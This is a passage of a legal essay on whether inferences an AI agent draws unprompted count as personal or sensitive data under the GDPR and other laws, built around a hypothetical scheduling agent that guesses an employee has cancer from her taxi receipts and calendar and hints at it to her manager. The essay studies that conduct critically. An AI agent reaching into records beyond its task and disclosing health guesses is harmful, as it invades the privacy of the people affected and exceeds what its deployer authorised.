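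It is less clear whether a guess counts as personal data if it exists only in a model's internal calculations and never as text. Darapaneni and colleagues report that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered the related question of whether a trained model contains personal data and chose to decide case by case, according to whether someone could extract the data. A similar approach to unwritten guesses would probably leave most of them outside the law until the agent acted on them.

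### A note about "Employee 4417"

Many companies replace names with codes before sending records to a vendor. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation if the company keeps the key separately and protects it. If the vendor's system holds only "Employee 4417 is probably having cancer treatment", it isn't obvious that the vendor holds personal data.

The leading case is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The board gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which never had access to the key linking codes to commenters. Five complaints followed because the board's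 privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, found that the board had broken its duty to inform people. A lower EU court annulled that decision, partly because the supervisor had not considered whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

The CJEU set aside the lower court's judgment but accepted much of its reasoning. It rejected the supervisor's argument that pseudonymised data is personal data for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The comments were personal data for the board, which had the key, but might not be for a recipient such as Deloitte if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify people in other ways, such as by checking the comments against other sources. The risk of identification has to be insignificant, taking into account the cost and time required and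 the technology available.

However, the court ruled against the board on the duty to inform. That duty applies when an organisation collects data from people, and one of its purposes is to let them decide whether to provide the data. The board therefore had to judge identifiability at that moment and from its own position, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify anyone, and it should have included Deloitte in the notice. The court also held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, citing the exam case. It sent the rest of the dispute back to the lower court.

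Chiara (2025) explains in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* that a recipient can treat such data as non-personal only if it cannot identify anyone itself and does not pass the data to others who can. If it does pass the data to them, the data becomes personal for both. Dana's vendor would have trouble meeting the second condition, because the agent sends its output back to a manager who knows who Employee 4417 is.

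The vendor may also be able to work out who Employee 4417 is by itself. The agent has seen calendar entries, taxi routes and perhaps the text of Dana's emails, any of which may identify her. Lermen and colleagues' experiments with a search agent don't prove that Employee 4417 is identifiable, but they weaken the argument that identifying her would be too expensive to try. This matters because the court's test depends on the technology available at the time.

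A vendor that runs the agent on the employer's instructions is normally a processor. Chiara notes that the court did not decide how its approach applies to processors, because the supervisor raised the point too late. A processor might claim that it holds no personal data and has none of a processor's duties. Chiara suggests that because a processor acts on the controller's behalf, the controller's ability to identify people should decide whether the data is personal. On that reading, the note stays personal data while the vendor works for Dana's employer. A recipient with its own purposes would be judged by its own means of identifying people.

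The UK position is similar. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's commentary *IT and data*, under the ICO's guidance data may be effectively anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying people. The guidance does not settle whether people must still be told about the transfer. The European Commission has proposed writing a version of the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

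### Australia and India

Regulators elsewhere mostly give the same answer on whether inferences are covered, but they impose different duties. California's privacy statute explicitly covers inferences. In its *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products*, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, applies the Privacy Act to all uses of AI that involve personal information. Bird & Bird's *Australia’s Privacy Regulator releases new guidance on artificial intelligence (AI)*, a law firm's summary, explains that the duties cover a system's outputs as well as its inputs. One duty is to collect personal information only if it is reasonably necessary for the organisation's functions.

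An organisation that creates personal information is collecting it, so duties that begin with collection apply to the inference itself. The lettings company in the ICO's example would need to show that it reasonably needed the reliability rating, even if it had a good reason to hold the tenant's application. An agent that writes notes unprompted would make this requirement harder for its deployer to meet, because the agent collects the information before anyone has considered whether the note is necessary.

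India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 defines personal data as data about a person who can be identified from that data or "in relation to" it. Darapaneni and colleagues consider this definition at least as broad as the European one, and point out that the Act does not distinguish data that people provide from data that others derive about them. The Act's duty of accuracy is narrower, requiring an organisation to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent when it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects the person. Darapaneni and colleagues think this duty suits inferences rather well, because it depends on how a statement is used and not on where it came from. The duty would clearly cover a summary that leads a manager to rearrange someone's work. Whether it covers an unread note in an agent's memory is less certain, because it may be hard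 to say in advance whether the agent is likely to use the note.

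## When does an inference turn ordinary data into sensitive data?

Dana's note is personal data, so her employer needs a lawful reason to keep it. Article 9 of the GDPR adds a condition that is much harder to meet for special category data, which covers certain subjects, including health. The note names an illness, so Article 9 almost certainly applies to it. It is less obvious whether Article 9 also applies to the taxi receipts, which are ordinary expense records until somebody reads them alongside the calendar.

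### The ban and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR starts by banning organisations from processing data that reveals a person's race or ethnic origin, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs or union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Health data covers a person's past, present and future condition, and the GDPR's preamble includes the risk of a disease, whatever the source of the information. A guess that someone may become ill is therefore health data, just like their hospital file.

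The ban has ten exceptions. The best known is explicit consent, which Dana never gave, and regulators doubt that employees can freely give it to their employers. Employers may also process health data where employment law requires it, as with sick pay, or for occupational medicine under a duty of secrecy. None of these exceptions covers an unrequested guess by scheduling software. The ban also doesn't apply to information that people have manifestly made public about themselves, but this wouldn't cover an agent's use of Dana's forum posts about her father, because the health information in them is his.

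The list leaves out legitimate interests, the ground companies often rely on for ordinary data. Dana's employer could argue that its legitimate interest in planning cover for absences outweighs the effect on her. That argument is no longer enough once Article 9 applies, so it matters a great deal which data count as sensitive.

The wording of the ban leaves this unclear. Article 9 covers data "revealing" someone's ethnicity, politics, religion or union membership, but data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Read literally, it would cover a surname that suggests ethnic origin, but might not cover a taxi receipt that suggests an illness, because the receipt concerns a ride.

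### From a spouse's name to a doping ban

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with this difference in *Case C-184/20* (2022), usually called *OT*. OT ran a Lithuanian organisation that received public money, and the country's ethics commission sanctioned him for failing to declare his private interests. If he had filed the declaration, the commission would have published it online, including his partner's name. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can usually work out a partner's sex from it, and then the sexual orientation of both people.

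The court held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data that reveals sexual orientation only through what the law firm Wiggin's summary describes as "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The judges accepted that "concerning" suggests a more direct link than "revealing", but they declined to apply a different rule to each, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data refers to data that reveals a person's health status. It was enough that the published name could reveal sexual orientation, without proof that any reader had made the deduction.

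The court went further in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Meta was collecting data on its users' visits to other websites and apps. A visit to a gay dating site or a political party's page, for example, can reveal the visitor's sexual orientation or political views. The court held that Article 9 applies to such data whether or not the company wants to learn anything sensitive, and whether or not the information is correct. Article 9 therefore covers the record of a visit to a party's website even if the visitor votes for a rival party. By the same reasoning, Dana's note is health data even if she is well and her father is the patient.

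Under the judgment, a single sensitive item also brings a whole dataset under the ban if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection. This could be a serious problem for agents that copy entire mailboxes. Most people's mail includes at least one message about somebody's health, and an agent will copy that message unless something filters the mail first.

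In the *Lindenapotheke* case of October 2024, a competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, claiming that he processed customers' health data without explicit consent. The court held that a customer's name, delivery address and the details of the medicine were health data, even though the customer was only probably the patient. If the order identified another person, such as a relative at a different address, it could also be health data about that person. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the court, had thought any conclusion about a customer's health was too uncertain, because the medicines did not need a prescription and customers might have been buying them for someone else.

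After *Lindenapotheke* it was hard to see what would fall outside the category of sensitive data. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* (2024), a journal commentary on the judgment, asks what limits, if any, the category still has. The CJEU set one in July 2026 in *Case C-474/24* (2026), known as *NADA Austria*. Four athletes had objected to Austrian anti-doping bodies publishing their names, offences and ban lengths. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), from a Dutch legal consultancy, the court repeated its broad reading but held that a bare report of a doping violation is not, in principle, health data, because it does not allow any conclusion about the athlete's health.

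Naming the banned substance can change that. An athlete might have taken it for a medical condition without applying for an exemption, and a reader who knows what the drug treats could deduce the condition. The substance may also reveal a risk to the athlete's future health. The court said only that such a deduction "cannot be ruled out", which is a low threshold.

Dana's availability rating is like the bare doping report. A low score alone reveals nothing about her health, since people are unavailable for many reasons. If the agent added "because of weekly hospital visits", the rating would be more like a report that names the drug. But the agent still processed health data when it used its guess about her illness to calculate the rating, even if the published number doesn't show that guess.

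### The Snapchat chatbot

A German court has since applied these rulings to an AI system. Snapchat, a photo and messaging app for people aged 13 and over, includes a ChatGPT-based chatbot called My AI. Before their first chat, users must tap "Okay" on a single notice that the chatbot may use what they tell it to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including the advertising. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, sued Snap's London subsidiary over this in March 2024. On 17 September 2026, the regional court in Cologne (Landgericht Köln, *33 O 120/24*) decided every point in the federation's favour.

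*Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot* (2026), by the German lawyer Clemens Pfitzer, is the fullest account of the case and sets out Snap's defences. The subsidiary argued that it was not responsible because its American parent collected the data. It also argued that it processed only non-sensitive data, that the advertisements in My AI matched the context of a chat rather than a personal profile, and that its legitimate interests covered the processing. Its most original argument was that users who tell the chatbot sensitive things against the company's advice force the data on it, and that Article 9 does not cover such an "imposed collection".

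The court rejected this, relying on *Meta Platforms*, under which it doesn't matter whether a company intends to obtain sensitive data. *LG Köln*, by Föhlisch, quotes the judges' further reasoning that My AI's opening invitation to ask it all kinds of questions encourages users to share personal information. A subpage of Snap's privacy site advised against sharing sensitive details, but the court called this a non-binding recommendation that most users would never see. It added that teenagers are less aware of the risks than adults and therefore more likely to confide in a chatbot.

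The argument about contextual advertising failed because Snap itself said it used the text of users' messages to decide whether to show an advertisement and which one. That was processing for advertising, whether or not Snap kept a lasting profile.

Snap had not obtained explicit consent and did not claim to, and the court held that tapping "Okay" was not valid consent. Snap could not rely on legitimate interests instead, because Article 9 displaces the general grounds where it applies. The court found that Snap would have lost even without Article 9, because it had not told users about its legitimate interest when it collected their data. The court did not decide whether that interest outweighed the users' own, but doubted that it would have, given the number of minors Snap addresses.

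The court found the London subsidiary at least jointly responsible with its parent, so users can assert their rights against either company. The subsidiary's terms of service gave it extensive rights over users' content and reserved the right to personalise advertising, and its website described it as the service provider. If a corporate group divides its contracts and servers among different companies, the contracts may determine which companies are responsible.

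The court ordered Snap to stop the practice described in the notice or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also banned pre-ticked consent boxes and the preselection of alcohol and gambling as advertising topics for minors. The order on My AI covers only the advertising practice described in the notice. Rijo (2026) reports in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* that the federal and North Rhine-Westphalian data protection authorities submitted statements and that the court adopted reasoning from both. The federation can enforce the order provisionally if it deposits €20,000 as security.

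The judgment was not final in mid-October. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026) cites a report in *Der Spiegel* that Snap planned to challenge it, and a higher court could still rule differently.

The users in this case typed the sensitive facts themselves, so the judges did not have to decide when an inference counts as sensitive data. Their reasoning still leaves Dana's employer in a difficult position. The company's own software wrote the guess about cancer, so nobody forced it on the company. The employer could point out that its staff are adults and that a scheduling agent does not invite people to confide in it. But calendars are full of medical appointments, so the employer would struggle to claim that it did not expect health data. Pfitzer expects the reasoning to extend to customer service bots and appointment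 assistants.

### Four tests for a taxi receipt

Lawyers could use at least four tests to decide when ordinary data becomes sensitive. Data could count as sensitive if anyone could infer something sensitive from it, if such an inference is reasonably likely, if the organisation intends to make one, or if somebody has already made one. The table applies each test to Dana's case.

| Test | Receipts before the note | Receipts after the note | The note |
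|---|---|---|---|
| Any possible inference | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Reasonably likely inference | Sensitive as a weekly series beside the calendar, probably not one by one | The same, since the evidence has not changed | Sensitive |
| Intended inference | Ordinary | Ordinary, since nobody set out to learn about her health | Disputable, although it names an illness |
| Inference actually drawn | Ordinary | Sensitive, at least in the agent's hands | Sensitive |

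If any possible inference were enough to make data sensitive, an accounts department would need an Article 9 exception to reimburse a taxi to a hospital or process a canteen order without pork. Few organisations could comply. *NADA Austria* suggests that the court does not want to go this far, since someone could always speculate about why an athlete took drugs.

An intention test would let businesses keep ordinary records without worry, but it gives the worst result for Dana. Because nobody at her employer wanted to know about her health, the company could run an agent that makes guesses about health every day and never be subject to Article 9. *Meta Platforms* rules this test out, and Snap's argument about imposed data was largely an attempt to revive it.

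If data became sensitive only when somebody drew the inference, companies would not have to guess what their records might reveal. But an organisation must have its exception before it processes sensitive data, and under this test Dana's employer would learn that it needed one only when it was already in breach. The test is also hard to reconcile with *OT*, where the court did not require that anyone had actually drawn the inference.

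The remaining test, whether the inference is reasonably likely, is close to what the court does in practice, although the judges have never put it in those words or said how likely the inference must be. In *Lindenapotheke* it was enough that the customer was probably the patient. A classifier like the one in the earlier example, whose flags are right 27 percent of the time, might or might not meet that standard. One receipt for a taxi to a hospital probably would not, because visitors and staff go there too. Receipts every Tuesday, combined with absences every Tuesday and a request for flexible hours, probably would. They suggest that Dana or someone close to her is receiving treatment, and Article 9 does not require a diagnosis. If the patient is her father, the receipts would be health data about him only if the reader could identify him.

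Who reads the data also matters. ICTRecht suggests that organisations consider whether an average reader could make the connection. An expenses clerk who processes two hundred receipts an hour will not notice the pattern in Dana's Tuesdays, but an agent with access to the calendar might notice it in its first week. Giving the agent that access can therefore change the legal status of the records, even if the records themselves stay the same. The employer is best placed to consider this when it decides which systems to connect. After the *OT* judgment, the law firm VBB warned in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that deleting the obviously medical fields may not be enough, because a system can reach the same result through proxies.

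The CJEU delivered all four judgments after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take account of them but need not follow them. The ICO's guidance has also been more cautious about classifying inferences as special category data. Under that guidance, an inference has counted if the organisation can draw it with reasonable certainty, and an educated guess has otherwise counted only if the organisation uses it to treat someone differently. The receipts alone might therefore not be special category data in the UK, though they would be in the EU. The agent's summary, which recommended cover for Dana because of her health, probably would be special category data even in the UK.

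### Solove's case against the category

If a receipt counts as sensitive data because of what software can infer from it, the category may grow as the software improves. Solove argued in October 2026 that inference makes it nearly impossible to determine which data is sensitive. His main example is the American retailer Target. The journalist Charles Duhigg reported in 2012 that the company identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins, which no legislator would list as sensitive.

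Solove thinks lawmakers face a problem whether or not the law treats inferences as sensitive data. If it ignores them, a company barred from asking customers whether they are pregnant can work it out from their shopping. If it counts them, most personal data becomes sensitive, since a company can infer religion from diet, race from address, and politics from restaurants and entertainment. Because models keep finding patterns that people had not noticed, nobody can list in advance all the data that could reveal something sensitive.

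Like Solow-Niederman, he thinks that inferences prevent people from controlling their personal data. He overstates the role of consent in Europe when he describes the GDPR as an opt-in system. The GDPR also allows processing on grounds other than consent, and duties such as accuracy apply whether or not anyone consented. His objection to the category of sensitive data does not depend on this description.

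Solove set out his alternative in an earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He would have the law regulate each collection, use or transfer of data according to the harm or risk it creates, instead of sorting data by type. This gives sensible results in Dana's case. Reimbursing her taxis is harmless, letting an agent combine the receipts with her calendar creates some risk, and telling her manager about a suspected illness can damage her career. The law would be strictest about the summary, and nobody would need to decide whether a taxi receipt counts as sensitive data.

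One reply is that harm is harder to prove than whether data belongs to a sensitive category. The German consumer federation won its case without having to show that an advertisement had harmed any teenager, because Article 9 forbids the processing itself. Under a harm-based law, Snap could have disputed whether an advertisement that follows a chat about heartbreak injures anyone, and American courts already tend to overlook inferences that never leave the system. A risk-based law avoids some of this because it applies before any injury, but the company would usually assess the risk, and Dana's employer would have rated a scheduling agent as harmless.

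Risk may also be hard to assess without categories of sensitive data. The summary is risky because it is about illness, and an assessor without a list of sensitive subjects would soon need to write one. Article 9 works reasonably well for what an agent produces, because a sentence that mentions cancer is easy to classify and a company can search an agent's memory and messages for such sentences. Solove's objection applies mostly to inputs, such as a lotion purchase or a taxi ride, which could mean many different things. He is right that the court's approach leaves companies unsure how to treat their source records, but this seems a better reason to regulate the combining of records by risk than to drop the category for the resulting statements.

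### The Digital Omnibus

A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, leaked in November 2025. It would have limited most of Article 9's protection to data that "directly reveal" a trait. That would have undone *OT*, since a partner's name reveals orientation only by deduction. Dana's receipts would have become ordinary data, however many there were. Her note would have stayed sensitive only if a sentence naming an illness counted as revealing it directly, even when the sentence is a guess.

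The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published later that month but included a new exception for AI. Developers and operators of AI systems could process special category data that ends up in their systems incidentally, but they would have to take measures to avoid collecting it and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent the system from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it to others.

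The exception could help an employer whose agent comes across a medical appointment in a calendar. It would help much less with the note, because deleting one sentence from an agent's memory takes little effort, and the conditions are meant to prevent outputs like the summary to Dana's manager. Models that had absorbed sensitive facts in training would be harder cases, because nobody can simply delete a line from them.

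The EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change, and adds provisions on AI. The Council and the European Parliament must agree on a common text before any of this becomes law.

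## Who is responsible for an inference that nobody asked for?

If Dana complains about the note, everyone involved can say they never intended it. Her employer wanted a scheduling tool and never asked for a guess about her health. The vendor wrote no code that looks for cancer. The company behind the language model has never heard of her. Even if all this is true, somebody still has to delete the note, answer her questions and perhaps pay a fine. Under the GDPR, most of those duties fall on the controller.

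### Who decides why and how

A controller decides, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. In guidelines drafted in 2020 and finalised in 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) distinguishes "essential means", which only a controller may decide, from technical details that it can leave to a processor. According to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Publishes Guidelines on the Concepts of Controller*, the essential means are which data to process and about whom, how long to keep it, and who may have access. A controller doesn't need access to the data, so it doesn't matter that Dana's note is on the vendor's servers.

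Regulators look at who actually made these decisions. Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors* explains that a contractual label usually stands unless there is reason to doubt it, but a company that uses the data for its own purposes is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. Some roles follow from the relationship between the parties, so an employer is normally the controller of data about its staff. The employer here is the organisation, not the person in HR who switched the agent on.

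Agents complicate the test because several groups influence what they write. The AEPD names the developers who design and tune an agent, the team that configures it, and the user who sets its goal. The ICO lists uncertainty about roles along this supply chain among the new risks of agents. The AEPD's comparison with a human assistant also helps classify companies. A travel agency that books trips for an employer's staff is a processor, and so is a company whose agent does the same.

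### Everyone who handled Dana's note

| Party | What it decided | Likely role | What could change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | To use an agent for scheduling, which records it reads, and who gets the summaries | Controller | The vendor adds a purpose of its own |
| Vendor | How the software works, within what the employer approved | Processor | It uses the notes for itself |
| Model provider | How the model handles requests | Processor working for the vendor | It keeps the prompts to train new models |
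| Website with clinic timetables | Nothing about Dana | None, if it can't link the query to a person | The query contains her name |
| Manager | How to arrange cover, as part of the job | Part of the employer | The manager uses the hint privately |
| Agent | Nothing, in law | None | Only new legislation |

The vendor's role is less certain than the table suggests. Suppose its software keeps notes for a year by default and nobody at Dana's employer looked at the setting. How long to keep data is an essential means of processing, so the vendor seems to have made a controller's decision. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB says a provider may offer a predefined service if the customer makes the final decision to approve it and can request changes. Dana's employer formally approved the one-year period when it signed up, but a small furniture company may not have been able to get a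 different period from a large software vendor. The AEPD concedes that online services often change their terms unilaterally, but still expects the controller to keep checking them.

JD Supra's *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines* notes that the same organization may be a controller for some processing and a processor for the rest. A model provider is a processor for the employer when it answers the vendor's requests. If it also stores the prompts, including taxi receipts, to train its next model, it is the controller of that training. The AEPD mentions retraining and security as typical extra uses and accepts that some of them may be lawful.

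Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. If the vendor searched its customers' notes to sell a study of sickness absence, it would need its own legal basis and Article 9 exception, and it would have to tell Dana. Her employer would still be responsible for its own use of the note and for choosing a vendor without sufficient guarantees.

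Companies may also be joint controllers when one sets up a platform or standard tool and the others can decide how to configure it, according to the National Law Review. In 2018 the CJEU held that a German education company with a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible for collecting the data behind Facebook's visitor statistics. The company had chosen the audience criteria for the statistics, though it received only anonymous figures. By analogy, if Dana's employer received benchmark reports that the vendor compiled from all its customers' notes, the two would probably be joint controllers of that analysis. Dana could then assert her rights against either, as Snapchat users can after the Cologne judgment. Joint responsibility covers only operations that both companies helped determine, so the employer would not be responsible for what the vendor did with the analysis afterwards.

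When the manager reads the summary, they act as part of the employer. But if they passed the hint to a friend at a company where Dana had applied for a job, they would become the controller of that disclosure.

The agent cannot hold any of these roles. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD's position is that the agent carries out the processing, but the law attributes it to whoever deploys the agent and decides its purposes. Darapaneni and colleagues agree that the agent is the controller's instrument. They add that this establishes who answers for the processing, but not whether anyone had authorised what the agent did, or whether it was proportionate or reversible.

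### A friend's assistant

Suppose a friend of Dana's has a personal assistant agent that reads their messages to each other and stores the same guess about cancer. The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activities, so Dana has no claim under it against her friend. But its preamble says the law does apply to companies that provide the means for such activities, so the assistant's provider still has duties, though it is awkward to call it a processor when the customer it works for is exempt. The ICO expects these assistants to hold information about third parties like Dana. The AEPD leaves home use out of its guide.

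The household exemption is narrow. In 2003 the CJEU refused it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had published a web page about her fellow volunteers. She wrote that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The court held that publishing the page was not a household activity, because anyone on the internet could read it, and that the foot injury was health data. The EDPB recently took a similar position on smart glasses. In a news item that Europrivacy reposted, the board explains that someone who shares footage on a public social media account, or wears the glasses for work, is a controller.

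A manager who connects a private assistant to a work mailbox would therefore be outside the exemption. The employer is probably the controller if it allowed or tolerated the assistant, but a manager who ignored a clear ban may be personally responsible. The ICO warns that staff who experiment with agents may soon be processing personal information in ways nobody anticipated, and that some agents exist only for a single task. It will be hard to establish afterwards who approved such an agent.

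### Can an employer decide on something it didn't foresee?

Dana's employer still has a serious argument. A controller is whoever determines the purpose of the processing, and nobody at the company set out to learn about Dana's health. An HR officer who looked through her receipts out of curiosity would have been acting for private reasons and might have become a controller instead of the company. On this view, the agent's guess also fell outside its job, and it does not become the company's decision just because there is no officer to blame.

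A case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 contact-tracing app supports part of this argument. Lithuania's public health centre chose a company to develop the app but never bought it, and the company released it anyway. The CJEU held in December 2023 that a regulator may fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor pursued its own purposes, departed from the framework the controller had set, or acted in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had agreed to. An employer could argue that a scheduling tool that diagnoses staff has departed from the framework the employer set.

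But the rest of that judgment hurts the employer's case. The court held that the health centre could be a controller because it had helped decide what the app was for and how it would work, even though it had not processed any data itself or expressly agreed to the app's release. The centre would have avoided this by expressly objecting before the release. Dana's employer did far more. It chose the agent, connected the records and decided that managers would get the summaries.

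The exceptions also require a processor that acted on its own initiative. Neither the vendor nor the employer decided to guess Dana's illness. If neither company determined the purpose, the note would have no controller, and the GDPR would stop protecting people wherever software becomes hard to predict. Companies would then have an incentive to test their agents as little as possible.

The employer chose the note's purpose, which was to predict when Dana would be away, but it didn't choose a method that involved her health. But a purpose applies to a set of operations, not to each sentence the software writes. Similarly, a company that hires a careless payroll clerk is still the controller of the payslips. The ICO makes the related point that organisations can't fully control how an agent behaves, but they do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate.

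So the employer is probably the controller of the note. Foreseeability matters more to whether it is at fault. In Deutsche Wohnen, decided on the same day as the Lithuanian case, the CJEU held that regulators may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. Under Article 82, a company also avoids paying compensation if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. An employer taken by surprise might escape a fine, but it would still have to delete the note and respond to Dana.

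It is becoming difficult for organisations to claim that they didn't foresee an agent's unrequested inference. The ICO tells them to assess whether an agent could infer and use special category data even when its stated purpose doesn't involve any. The AEPD tells them to assume that complex systems will produce failures. An employer who read either regulator's guidance before connecting a calendar to an expenses system would have had a warning that covers this case.

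The employer has the strongest case when the vendor changed the product. If the vendor added a "wellbeing insights" feature that looks for signs of illness, and switched it on without telling its customers, then the vendor chose the new purpose and Article 28(10) fits. The employer would become responsible again if it noticed the feature and left it running.

### Does an unsolicited inference breach purpose limitation?

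The principle of purpose limitation in Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Darapaneni and colleagues argued in October 2026 that an agent breaks this principle when it infers a protected attribute without being asked. In their example, an agent that handles loan repayments infers from an account holder's name and address that she is probably a woman in a small town, so that it can write to her in a suitable tone. She gave her name to get a loan, and nobody told her that the lender would classify her by sex. In their view, that makes the inference unlawful without any need to consider discrimination. They make the argument under India's data protection act and acknowledge that the Indian regulator has not tested it.

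The argument is stronger in India than in Europe. According to the same book, the Indian act has no compatibility test, so a new purpose needs consent unless it is one of the uses the act lists. The GDPR permits further processing if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, whether the data is sensitive, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards.

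The three records behind Dana's note differ in how well their use fits their original purpose. She asked for flexible hours so that somebody would arrange her schedule, and the request was used for exactly that. Using her calendar to plan cover is close to what calendars are for. She submitted the taxi receipts to get her money back, which has little to do with planning her work. Using them for planning led to a statement about cancer, and her manager received a hint of it. This use is very probably incompatible with the original purpose. But the breach began when someone connected the expenses system to a scheduling agent, and it would have been a breach even if the agent had written nothing about her health.

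This makes it harder to show that the inference itself is a violation. Suppose the agent had guessed that Dana was ill from only the calendar and the request for flexible hours. The employer could say that it used both records for scheduling and that the guess was part of scheduling, so there may be no second purpose. The better objection is that the guess was unnecessary, because a planner only needs to know that Dana is away on Tuesdays. An unnecessary guess breaches data minimisation, a different principle in Article 5, and because this one concerns health, it also breaches Article 9.

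As a general rule about unsolicited inferences, the argument would be too broad. An agent that notices that Dana prefers meetings before noon has also drawn a conclusion nobody requested, and few people would call that unlawful. Darapaneni and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their claim to protected attributes. Under the GDPR, though, sensitivity is only one factor in the compatibility test, so support for that limit has to come mostly from Article 9.

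An employer could also try to avoid liability through a broad privacy notice, telling staff that it processes their data for "workforce planning, including patterns of absence". The ICO is worried about purposes broad enough to cover anything an agent might do, and wants a specific purpose for each stage of processing. A regulator could find this purpose too vague to count as specified. Even if the notice were upheld, it would defeat only the claim about purpose limitation, not those under minimisation and Article 9.

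There is some evidence that people judge inferences roughly as the principle does. Most of the chatbot users in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) tied their comfort to whether the use of an inference matched their reason for sharing the text, such as getting a document edited. They tolerated more discomfort when the inference seemed useful for the system to know. This pattern is interesting because people often object to everything in interviews and surveys of this kind. Dana would presumably be stricter, because she gets no benefit from the agent's guess and never chose to talk to it.

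### When one company scores and another acts

So far the guess has stayed within one employer. The CJEU's *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21), also from December 2023, concerns guesses that one company makes and passes to others. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A woman was refused a loan after the lender received her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA told her the score and, in general terms, how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions.

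Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that calculating a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the protection would have had a gap, because the lender usually doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency, which does, would have had no duty to explain it. As Darapaneni and colleagues summarise it, the law treats a prediction as the decision once somebody relies on it decisively.

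Suppose Dana works for a staffing agency that lends her to other companies. The agency's agent gives her a low availability rating because of its guess about her health, and a client's agent drops everyone with a low rating from the rota. Under *SCHUFA*, the staffing agency made an automated decision about Dana by producing the rating, even though the client acted on it. Because the rating reflects that guess, Article 22 would allow it only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The client remains responsible for what it did with the rating.

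The effect on Dana has to be significant, however. The AEPD looks for a decision that could seriously affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Losing shifts would probably qualify, but having a colleague cover for her on Tuesdays probably wouldn't.

*SCHUFA* applies less clearly to a remark that nobody meant as a score. The credit agency sold its scores for the use the lender made of them, while Dana's summary contained a passing hint. The court's test concerns how much the recipient relied on the output, which suggests the author's intentions don't matter. But it is harder to show that a manager relied on half a sentence than that a lender relied on a score.

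Companies often have a person review the output before a decision is made, which can take the decision outside Article 22. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a reviewer at the lender who approves about three hundred of the agent's proposals a day. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person takes the blame for harm they lacked the time or information to prevent. In their view, the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly, and the lender is still responsible for the result. No court has yet divided responsibility between a company that runs an agent and the employee who approves its proposals. Under an older rule in medicine, clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign.

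### What the two regulators want employers to do

Neither the AEPD's guide nor the ICO's January 2026 report is binding, and the AEPD calls its guide an introductory study. When the guide came out in February, IAPP (2026) described it as the first guidance this detailed on agents from a European data protection authority. Both documents matter in practice because the regulators that wrote them enforce data protection law, which is binding.

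The ICO gives organisations two options when an agent might infer special category data. They can make sure they have a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition and that people know such data might be inferred, or they can use technical measures to stop the agent from inferring it. Dana's employer has no Article 9 condition for guessing at illnesses, so only the second option is open to it.

The simplest measure is to limit what the agent can read. The ICO says organisations shouldn't give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. The AEPD applies a "need to know" principle to each step of a task, so an agent checking the grammar of an email wouldn't see the recipient's name, and an agent sending it wouldn't analyse the text. In Dana's case, the scheduling agent would have had no access to the expenses system.

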